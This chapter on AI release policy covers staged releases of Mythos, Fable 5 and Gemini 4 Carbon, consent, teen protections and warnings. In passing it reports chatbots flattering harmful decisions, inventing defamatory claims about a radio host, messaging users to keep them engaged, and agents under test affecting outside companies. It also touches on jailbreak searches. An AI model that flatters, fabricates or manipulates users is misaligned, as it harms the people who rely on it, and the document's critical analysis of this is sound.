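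OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good. It also planned to try some updates first on people who volunteered to give feedback. Volunteers might well notice flattery sooner than a random sample of users, since they would be looking for faults, but they would probably include fewer people in distress. OpenAI had considered the update fairly subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. It was the latest of several major updates to GPT-4o, so a rule requiring staged release only for new models would not have covered it.

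### Restricted releases in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, instead of releasing it to the public, offered it to members of a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations got access. According to Willison, the company thought the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page safety report on the model, its first for a model it wasn't offering commercially.

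Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic published this figure before widening access. It is evidence of the programme's benefits, but little evidence that the model would be safe if released to the public.

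Anthropic said that before a public release it must have safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. In the 2 June announcement it wrote that it didn't have them yet and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". The company had been testing them for weeks, so the 2 June statement may have been cautious or out of date. But Anthropic hadn't said what result would count as strong enough, so outsiders couldn't tell what had changed in seven days.

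The safety evidence for Fable 5 came out on launch day, and parts of it were strong. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests, and found none. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Independent experts could read this evidence before using the model, but they had no time to check it before everyone else got access.

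Three days later the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials seemed worried about a jailbreak, although their letter gave no details. Anthropic argued that the method it had seen revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't force a company to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

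Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, after adding new safeguards. Anthropic had first restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The episode shows why a company should settle the conditions for withdrawal in advance. If Anthropic and the government had already agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawal, they could have argued about whether this one qualified, and customers would have known what to expect.

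Google moved faster, announcing Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and giving it first to selected cyber defenders, with plans to add partners from its Fairwind programme. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* explains that early access lets defenders such as governments and healthcare providers prepare before new threats arrive. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that the programme had more than 650 partners and required applicants to pass a background check, use secure logins, keep records of use and promise not to share access.

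On 10 November, 13 days after the announcement, Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that consumers needed a subscription starting at 100 dollars a month. The price limits how many people use the model, but criminals can pay it as easily as anyone else.

Google did publish evidence before widening access. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) lists results from the October announcement, including a test in which every attempt to plant hidden instructions for the model failed. Google was also taking part in the government's voluntary testing. But results published on the first day couldn't include anything the defenders learned in the next 13 days. Google had also promised wider access "as soon as possible" without naming a condition for it.

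| Model | First users | Time until wider release | Evidence published by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Four research groups | Nine months | Partners' studies, a search for misuse, a detector |
| Mythos Preview, followed by Fable 5 | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Nine weeks, with added filters | Safety report in April; tests of Fable 5's filters on launch day |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected cyber defenders | 13 days, for paying users | Google's own tests, from the first day |

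Solaiman wrote in 2023 that stages had no standard length, but that substantial research on social effects generally takes weeks, months or even years. Thirteen days may be enough for defenders to patch their most urgent flaws, but it isn't long enough to learn how a model affects people who talk to it every evening.

### Rivals and open weights

Competition limits how long a stage can last. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Once other companies release such models, holding back Mythos would protect hardly anyone from the kinds of attack it makes possible. Defenders benefit from the delay only if they can act before it ends, and Anthropic found that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. Helping defenders fix flaws may therefore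 do more good than extending the stage by another month.

Open weights are harder to stage because each step is permanent. OpenAI published weights at every stage of the GPT-2 release, so it could stop before the next stage but could not withdraw the weights it had already published. A developer can start with a hosted version, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion, but it then has to keep the weights from leaking. Testing the hosted model only with its safeguards on also misses what it can do without them, and users can remove them once the weights are public. The Middlebury group's work on GPT-2 is a better guide. Before publishing weights, a developer should have people retrain the model for the worst purposes they can think of and see what it can do.

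A developer that finds a serious danger this way has to withhold the weights entirely, because it has no smaller step that it can reverse. Staging is therefore a much weaker defence of open weights than of a chatbot on a company's own servers.

### Who gets in first

The first users determine what a company can learn. Engineers looking for flaws in a bank's software can tell it a lot about whether Mythos Preview finds real ones, but not how a related model will respond to a lonely 15-year-old. A random sample of the public, like the one in OpenAI's A/B test, would be more representative, although the people in it might not know they were testing anything.

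Early users also depend on the company for access, so they may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access. The board could pick groups that the company would overlook, and users could criticise the product without fear of losing access. The board would need some power over the company, which could otherwise ignore its choices.

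Staged release also disadvantages those left out. By June 2026 about 200 organisations could use Mythos Preview, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At most about one in a thousand of them had access. A small hospital outside the programme still benefits when the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw in software the hospital uses, but it gets no help with flaws in its own systems, which attackers may find with the next model a rival developer releases.

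### Whether restricted access concentrates power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting powerful models could be more dangerous than sharing them. He had himself warned in 2019 that models like GPT-2 could fill the internet with plausible text that nobody could filter out. The 2023 essay criticizes proposals to license the development of advanced models, but much of it also applies to staged release.

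Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose tool that is impossible to misuse, so the only way to prevent misuse of a model is to keep people from using it directly and offer them a narrow, controlled service. But people inside the company would still have the full model and could do far more than everyone else. In his view, that gap becomes extremely dangerous if AI becomes extremely powerful. Ambitious people will try to build their own full model, steal one or rise to the top of an organisation that controls one, and the public will have little to defend itself with. Howard would rather regulate harmful uses and support open models, so that many experts can look for threats and work on defences.

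Events in 2026 support part of this. Project Glasswing's launch partners, which included some of the richest companies in the world, got a tool that their smaller competitors couldn't buy. Fable 5 was a filtered public version of a model that selected organisations could use with fewer restrictions, an arrangement that closely resembles the two levels of access Howard described. In June, a government decided which nationalities could use it, without publishing its reasons.

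His remedy is less convincing. Howard is surely right that most people would use open models to create and protect, but for some harms the number of good users matters less than whether there is one bad one. A thousand biologists working on vaccines can't quickly undo an attack by someone who used the same model to make a virus. The case for openness is better in cybersecurity, because defenders can use a model to find flaws in their own software. But they need time to install the fixes, and if everyone had received Mythos Preview on the same day, attackers could have started using new flaws while maintainers were still reading the reports.

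Howard also argues that developing a model can't do harm, because models do nothing until somebody uses them. This was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, because developers now test agents by letting them act. In 2026, such tests affected outsiders before the public had access to the models. Open weights also don't make everyone equally able to use a model, since a company with a large data centre can run thousands of copies when a student can barely run one.

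The worry about power is strongest when a restriction has no end date. A few weeks' head start for people who fix widely used software benefits nearly everyone, but a permanent one mostly benefits those who have it. A company could meet much of Howard's objection by publishing its rules for who gets access, letting somebody else apply them, and setting a date when the restriction ends unless the company can show that the danger remains. Neither Anthropic nor Google set such a date in 2026.

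## Consumer choice and its conditions

At the end of a staged release, a company offers its model to everybody, and each person decides whether to use it. Defenders of early release argue that competent adults should be allowed to take risks that fall mainly on themselves, and that a ban imposes one judgement on people who value the benefits differently. Someone who lives two hours from a doctor may gladly use a chatbot that is sometimes wrong about medicines, while someone with a pharmacist next door has little reason to.

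### Mill and Feinberg

John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good isn't reason enough. Adults usually know their own circumstances better than officials do, and Mill thought a way of life was worth more to people who had chosen it themselves. He excluded children from the principle.

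Mill discussed the sale of poisons, which people can buy to kill rats or to commit murder. He accepted warning labels because any buyer would want to know that the product was poisonous. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because that would make honest purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. He preferred a register of each buyer's name, address and purpose, which would help to trace a murderer. The vetted access that AI companies now offer for cybersecurity works a little like Mill's register.

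John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may grab him without violating his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism, as he called it, stops people from hurting themselves only when the choice isn't truly their own, because they are misinformed, under pressure or in no state to decide. It also allows a short delay to find out whether the choice is their own. Hard paternalism overrides even a free and informed choice, and Feinberg rejected it. He thought that the graver and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary a choice has to be before others should leave it alone. On his view, a request for a recipe needs no scrutiny, but a plan to stop taking heart medicine might.

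### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, applied a similar default to new technology in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should generally be free to try new products and business models without asking permission first, and that anyone who wants a restriction should have to show that serious harm is likely. He thought that rules written to prevent the worst outcomes also prevent the best outcomes, and that people are good at adapting by trial and error. He made exceptions for dangers such as catastrophic or irreversible harm.

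Thierer's argument goes further than Mill's principle of liberty because it protects sellers as well as buyers. Mill called trade a "social act" because selling something affects other people, and he defended free trade on separate, economic grounds. An adult who wants to use a flawed chatbot can appeal to *On Liberty*, but the company that wants to sell it needs another argument, such as Thierer's claim that societies learn faster when they allow new technologies first and correct problems later. That claim depends on how quickly people notice the harm.

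### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appealed to adult freedom in defending plans to loosen ChatGPT's limits. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*, he said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful to many people without such problems. The company planned to allow more, including erotica for verified adults from December.

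After a backlash, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to R-rated films. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he kept two limits: OpenAI would still refuse content that harms others and would respond differently to users in a mental-health crisis. Mill would have recognised the first limit and Feinberg the second. The investor Mark Cuban objected that OpenAI couldn't keep children out reliably enough and that nobody yet knew how addictive language models could be.

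OpenAI missed the December date for ChatGPT's adult mode. It postponed the feature again, saying it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, gives several reasons. Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Advisers feared unhealthy emotional attachment, and some investors saw little profit for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. The company's age-estimation software was wrong about 10 percent of the time. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

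OpenAI couldn't reliably tell who was an adult or keep the output within the law, both of which were conditions of its own offer, so it retreated without renouncing the principle. Its retreat didn't take away anybody's liberty in Mill's sense, since a company may decline to sell something and other companies sell erotic chatbots.

### Starr's thousandfold estimate

People do seem to tolerate more danger from things they choose, and the engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), tried to measure how much more. He assumed that society had already reached acceptable balances of risk and benefit through trial, error and correction, so that accident records would reveal what people accept. He estimated the risk of death from various activities and put a money value on the benefits. He then plotted risk against benefit, separately for voluntary and involuntary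 activities. In both groups the risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit:

voluntary risk = a × B³

involuntary risk = c × B³

Here B is the benefit, and a and c are constants that set the height of each line. For the same benefit, the ratio of the two risks is a/c, which Starr read off the graph as about 1,000. He concluded that the public will accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about 1,000 times greater than imposed risks with the same benefit.

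Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data. The involuntary line had only four points: cars, airliners, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point along the benefit axis was arbitrary. (Counting airline passengers as involuntary is also odd, since most of them bought a ticket.) When Otway and Cohen fitted curves by computer, voluntary risk rose with about the 1.8th power of the benefit, and involuntary risk, leaving out natural hazards, with about the sixth. The ratio then changes with the benefit:

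(a × B^1.8) / (c × B^6) = (a/c) × B^−4.2

Each doubling of the benefit divides the ratio by about 18, and the difference disappears where the curves cross. Otway and Cohen called any single figure speculative.

They also showed how much the result depends on one estimate. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gives about $100. If the risk people should accept rises with the cube of the benefit, cutting the benefit tenfold cuts that risk a thousandfold. With the lower figure, the thousandfold gap between electricity and the voluntary line would disappear.

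Other researchers doubted that accident records show what risks people accept. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, summarises that study and later ones. People tended to consider the current risks of most activities too high, which undermines Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. They tolerated more risk from activities they thought very beneficial, as Starr had claimed, but familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe also affected how much risk they would tolerate. People who rated a risk as voluntary also tended to rate it as controllable and well known, so some of the effect Starr attributed to choice may come from feeling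 in control.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 survey with 83 Americans recruited online and found the ranking of risks almost unchanged, though voluntariness contributed more to the sense of dread than it had in the original study.

Choice matters to people, but nobody should use the figure of 1,000 to set a limit for chatbots. Britain's safety regulator tolerates a risk for workers only ten times higher than the one it lets businesses impose on the public. Otway and Cohen also point out that people made the decisions in Starr's data with imperfect information, so the records may show what they put up with unknowingly. This objection applies directly to AI.

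### What valid consent requires

In medical ethics, a patient's agreement counts only if the patient has the relevant information, understands it, is free to refuse and has the capacity to decide. These conditions give very different results for four people who might open the same chatbot.

| User | Information | Understanding | Freedom | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult drafting a letter | Enough for the task | Usually | Yes | Yes |
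| Employee required to use it | Depends on the employer | Varies | Little | Yes |
| Person in a mental-health crisis | Perhaps a warning seen months ago | Often reduced | Yes, formally | Doubtful, and may change within hours |
| Child | Written mostly for adults | Partial | Limited by school and friends | Not fully; a parent decides |

Defenders of consumer choice usually have in mind a case like an adult using a chatbot to write to a landlord, and in this case they are right. The user can read the letter before sending it, the likely mistakes are small, and anyone who dislikes chatbots can write the letter unaided. Banning the product for this use would prevent little harm.

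Even this user's information is limited. A company can't disclose a danger that nobody has discovered, such as the one Cuban raised about addiction. The product may also change after the user agrees to it. OpenAI didn't announce the flattering GPT-4o update beforehand, so the people who received it had agreed to a different version. A user who accepts a risk of "mistakes" has hardly agreed to a chatbot that praises a decision to stop eating.

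If a hospital requires its nurses to use a chatbot to summarise patients' notes, a nurse who thinks the summaries are unreliable can object, but may not be able to refuse without risking their job. Clicking "I agree" on the first day is therefore almost no evidence of whether the risk is acceptable. The hospital made the choice, so it should be responsible for the result. Patients also bear much of the risk, and may not know that the chatbot exists.

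Pressure can come from a product's design too. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents showing that Meta trained chatbots to message users first, in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention". This isn't coercion, because an adult can ignore a message. But when a lonely person keeps talking to a chatbot designed to draw them back, their continued use is weaker evidence that they want the product than continued use of a spreadsheet would be.

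A person in a mental-health crisis may have understood the risks when they opened the account, but their agreement then doesn't settle what they are capable of deciding during the crisis. Soft paternalism and Altman's exception for users in crisis both allow a company to step in here, much as the passer-by may at the bridge. Such users are hard to recognise, however. A novelist writing about suicide, or a nurse asking about doses, may look like somebody in danger, and being treated as incapable is itself a loss. Companies could let users decide in advance, while they are well, for example by naming a friend whom the company may contact if their messages become alarming. Few people would probably set this up, and those who most needed it might have nobody to name.

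For a child, a parent's permission stands in for consent. That works only if the parent knows what the product does.

### People who never chose the product

All this concerns harm to the user. When a chatbot harms someone else, the user's consent is irrelevant, however well informed.

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it invented an account in which Mark Walters, an American radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the account. The result is reasonable on those facts, since nobody was deceived. But warnings to the journalist helped defeat a claim by Walters, who had never agreed to them. If the journalist had believed the account and repeated it, Walters would have been harmed by a risk that the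 journalist had accepted and he had not.

Fake sexual images can harm people who never chose to use the product. After people used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs on the social network X, xAI first responded, in January 2026, by limiting image generation there to paying subscribers. A subscription may show that the customer wants the product, but it gives the woman in the photograph no say. The Take It Down Act, an American law of 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, though other people may have copied them by then.

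Fraud works the same way. Market choice goes wrong in such cases because the buyer ignores most of the cost. If an image tool is worth $10 to its user and does $30 of damage to someone else, a perfectly informed user will still buy it.

A user's consent covers only part of the risk from AI agents. Someone who lets an agent reorganise their files accepts that it may delete some of them, but those files may include other people's letters and medical records. The user also can't consent on behalf of a company whose computers the agent breaks into along the way. Nobody at Hugging Face, for example, had agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

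The argument from liberty is sound for a fairly large group of uses, in which a competent adult mostly risks their own time, money or health. It does not support releasing a system whose main dangers are scams, fake images or weapons. Releasing such a system needs a different defence, such as evidence that the harm is small or that the benefits outweigh it. Mill's principle even supports restrictions in these cases, because he allowed them only to prevent harm to others.

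### Is public release an experiment?

Some critics say that AI companies are experimenting on the whole public. Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, makes this charge in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill. He imagines a drug company announcing that it will deal with its medicine's known dangers by "gradual iterative deployment", and says nobody would take that seriously. He argues that AI companies should first test their products on informed volunteers in a controlled setting.

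The comparison between releasing AI to the public and experimenting on people has some merit. In a medical trial, an independent committee approves the plan, volunteers give informed consent and may leave at any time, and the researchers must stop if the danger becomes too great. American rules on human research mostly cover publicly funded studies and products such as drugs, so they usually don't apply to a company testing its own software. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people for a week to see whether this changed the mood of their posts. The researchers treated acceptance of the site's terms as consent, and many people were angry when they learned of the experiment two years later.

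But a trial of volunteers couldn't answer all of Mizrahi's questions. A few thousand people would be too few to reveal rare failures, and a trial among users wouldn't measure the harm to victims of fraud. Individual consent also becomes unworkable once a technology affects a whole society, because one person's refusal would stop everybody else from using it.

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, tried to solve this problem in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of it to judge its benefits and risks. He adapts the principles of medical ethics into 16 conditions for introducing such a technology responsibly. When not everyone affected can consent, he asks that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and that the people affected be informed, have some influence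 over it and be able to withdraw. The table compares some of his conditions with medical practice and with hosted chatbots.

| Matter | Medical trial | Van de Poel's conditions | Hosted chatbots in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Each volunteer consents | People are informed and have some influence | Users accept terms; others have no say |
| Approval | Independent ethics committee | Democratically legitimate body | Mostly the company's own decision |
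| Withdrawal | At any time | Possible for those affected | Easy for most users, impossible for a fraud victim |
| Scale | Small groups first | Deliberate scaling up, with risks contained | Stages for some models; others go straight to everyone |
| Vulnerable people | Excluded or specially protected | Excluded, protected or given particular benefit | Some protections for teenagers and people in crisis |
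| Stopping | Set out in the plan | Willingness and ability to adapt or stop | Possible, but seldom under rules fixed in advance |
| Injury | Depends on the country and the trial | Reversible, or else compensated | Usually requires a lawsuit |

Van de Poel also requires that there be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4o update would have failed this condition, because the company could have tested it for flattery before release.

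Defenders of release reply that every new product is partly an experiment. Nobody knew what cars would do to cities or what smartphones would do to sleep, and no ethics committee could have found out beforehand. This is true, and van de Poel's framework starts from much the same observation. It weakens the objection that AI companies are experimenting, since the same objection would apply to the bicycle, but it doesn't excuse a company that could have started smaller, warned people or agreed on stopping rules and failed to. Early cars killed many pedestrians before towns had traffic lights, so they are a poor precedent for doing without such measures.

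An A/B test, like the one OpenAI ran on that update, is an experiment. A test of two button colours doesn't need users' consent. But a company that wants to know whether a warmer personality makes lonely people more attached can ask for volunteers, so the objection that consent is impractical doesn't apply.

### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It adds protections and study tools to accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their accounts can receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

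*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, rated the product an "unacceptable risk". The institute had already run a full set of tests on ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch, it confirmed that its accounts were in the new mode and ran the same prompts again, more than 4,000 in all. This design is sensible because it can show what the new protections changed as well as how the product performs.

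*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally didn't give instructions for suicide or self-harm. But in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought a teenager needed a referral to crisis help, it didn't give one. It also fell below the institute's pass mark on three of five severe harms, even though that mark, 95 percent, allows some failures.

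The parental alerts caused the sharpest dispute. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert reached the parent. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a teenager's messages are.

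OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. If so, the older accounts may have produced alerts because their links were complete, but the published summary doesn't show whether this was the reason. If the links had been working, the lack of alerts from 13 accounts would suggest that fewer than about one in five such conversations triggers an alert. Testers could settle the matter by waiting a day after linking and repeating the test. Until linking finishes, parents may believe that the alerts are on when they are not.

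OpenAI's objection about linking doesn't explain the missed referrals, which occurred in ChatGPT's own replies. The company said its larger-scale data showed more hotline information appearing to users under 18 during the period, but that doesn't show what share of the teenagers who needed a hotline saw one. The institute's figure is also limited because it depends on testers' judgement about when a referral was warranted.

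The two sides also disagree about what some features are for. A teenager can leave parent-set Study Hours by deleting a short prefix from a message. The institute counts this as a failed control, while OpenAI told Axios that it deliberately made the feature flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. Either design is defensible if parents know which one they are getting. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says parents who trusted the announcement would expect a chatbot that warns them of trouble, doesn't act like a friend and won't just do the homework. He thinks the teen version differs little from the old one in all three respects. If he is right, many parents are giving permission based on a mistaken idea of what the product does.

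ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews, but this rating makes it hard to suspect the group of leniency. The group wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. The test gives good reason to fix the alerts and referrals, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether teenagers would be better off with no chatbot or with whatever they used instead.

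### Legal limits on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take steps to block sexually explicit material for these users. People injured by a violation can sue. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires a response to suicidal thoughts and regular reminders for users of all ages.

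California's legislature went much further in 2025 when it passed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. That is close to a zero-failure standard. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it might amount to a total ban for minors. He was probably right about its effect, given how often current models fail in long conversations, though supporters would say the evidence justified a ban. Character.AI imposed its own partial ban soon afterwards, ending open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025.

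SB 243's rules for minors apply when the operator knows a user's age, which gives operators some reason not to find out. A stricter law would require operators to check users' ages, including those of all adults.

### What age checks cost adults

A company can estimate a user's age or demand proof of it. OpenAI estimates it from signs such as the age of the account, the hours of use and the topics of conversation. Fortune (2025) reports that when OpenAI is not confident of a user's age, it gives them the under-18 version, which adults can leave by proving their age.

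If 100 million of a billion users are minors and the 10 percent error rate applies equally to minors and adults, the software would be wrong about 10 million minors and 90 million adults.

| Actual age | Users | Treated as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 100 million | 90 million | 10 million |
| 18 or over | 900 million | 90 million | 810 million |

Half of those placed in the teen version would be adults, while ten million minors would get the adult one. If OpenAI moves the cut-off to catch more minors, it will misplace more adults. These figures are illustrative, and the software may have improved since the *Financial Times* reported that rate. But the Youth AI Safety Institute found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days of testing, even when testers wrote that they were 13. OpenAI says a prediction can take up to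 two weeks and deliberately uses several signals, with some extra protection in the meantime. Waiting for several signals prevents a joke about being 13 from locking an adult out, but it also leaves some real 13-year-olds in the adult version.

Proof of age is more accurate but more intrusive. *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' on Hold Indefinitely*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that adults wrongly classed as minors complained, and that OpenAI offered them checks through an outside company, Persona. Such checks can link a person's legal identity to an account in which they have discussed their marriage or health. Adults without suitable documents may lose access, and others may stop asking about private matters. The data can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which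 a contractor held for age-related appeals.

In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, reasoning that the burden on adults was incidental to keeping the material from children. Such checks are harder to justify for a general chatbot, since most of what adults do with it is legal and suitable for a 15-year-old. Requiring identity documents from people who want help with a spreadsheet would intrude heavily on their privacy and do very little to protect children.

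Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen version proves OpenAI could switch off harmful features for adults too and chooses not to. This conclusion is hasty, because some of those features are harmful mainly to the young, and an adult may reasonably want a violent story. But few adults need a chatbot that hints at having feelings for them. OpenAI could start everyone on the safer settings and let adults turn off the ones they dislike. Only people who asked for a change would then have to submit documents to prove their age.

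## Warnings and information literacy

Defenders of early release often rely on warning adults that a chatbot can be wrong or manipulative, and expect people who know this to use it safely. Warnings are weaker than safer default settings, which protect even people who never read about a chatbot's faults.

Suppose a chatbot gives someone a wrong answer about a medicine. The user has to notice a warning, understand it, recognise that this answer is a bad one, and do something different, such as phoning a pharmacist. If each probability below counts only people who completed the earlier steps, the share of users the warning protects is

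P(notice) × P(understand) × P(recognise) × P(act)

With illustrative values of 80, 90, 60 and 70 percent for the four steps, the warning protects about 30 percent of users. Making the warning impossible to miss would raise that to only 38 percent. A user who checks every medical answer can skip the third step, but then the chatbot saves them little time.

### What literacy means and how researchers measure it

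Information literacy is the ability to find, judge and check information. Librarians taught it long before chatbots existed. AI literacy is the same ability applied to AI systems and their output. Researchers measure AI literacy in several ways, and a person can score well on one measure and badly on another.

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | SNAIL, a 31-item questionnaire on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use | People may overrate themselves |
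| Knowledge test | Questions about how AI works, with right and wrong answers | People may not apply what they know |
| Observed behaviour | Counting how often pupils question a poor answer | Slow, and limited to the task in the test |

Understanding how a language model works gives people a reason to doubt chatbots in general, but to know which answers to doubt, they need knowledge of the subject or a source to check. Somebody who can explain next-word probabilities may still have no idea whether two medicines are safe together. A pharmacist can spot a wrong dose without ever having heard of a language model.

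### Noticing and understanding a warning

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) looked for medical disclaimers in the answers of models released since 2022. The researchers put 500 health questions to 15 models, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI companies stop issuing medical disclaimers* (2025). Disclaimers appeared in about 26 percent of language models' answers in 2022 and in fewer than 1 percent in 2025. The researchers also tested models on medical images and found a similar decline. They worry that users will overestimate the authority of what they read, as Morton reports in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*.

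Other researchers have found far more warnings, partly because they count differently. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found a disclaimer or advice to seek care in 99 percent of answers. This broader count seems fairer, because being told to call an ambulance helps someone with chest pain more than being told that the chatbot isn't a doctor. In a test on back pain, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 82.8 percent of answers to written questions but only 28 percent of answers to those with images. Yet a person who uploads a scan probably needs a warning at least as much as one who types a question.

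Disclaimers may also do little to help users spot harmful answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the cases that produced more harmful answers were hardly any more likely to produce disclaimers.

Nearly everyone can understand the warning "AI can make mistakes", but it doesn't indicate how often or on what subjects. Publishing test scores doesn't help much. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) questions whether an ordinary user could interpret a score of 85 percent on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and recommends simpler summaries of how a model is likely to perform. A warning such as "Often gets local election deadlines wrong" would be much more informative to a voter.

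### Recognising a bad answer

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges between a patient and a medical chatbot. The advice was accurate in ten and inaccurate in five. Participants trusted the inaccurate advice about two points less on a seven-point scale. But on average 23 percent agreed that a piece of inaccurate advice was accurate, rising to 36 percent for one about a headache with disturbed vision. Participants also wrongly rejected about one in seven pieces of accurate advice.

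In Denecke and Gabarron's study, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Tentative wording made little difference to how confident the chatbot seemed, and people who rated their own health literacy highly were no less trusting. The study can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer, because the scenarios differed in other ways and everyone saw them in the same order. The researchers also judged the accuracy of the advice themselves, without a clinician's review.

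A general disclaimer cannot help users recognize which answers are wrong. If 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong and all 1,000 carry the same warning, each answer with a warning still has a one in ten chance of being wrong. A warning attached only to specific answers can be more useful. If it appears on 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones, an answer with the warning has a 47% chance of being wrong, compared with about 2% for an answer without it.

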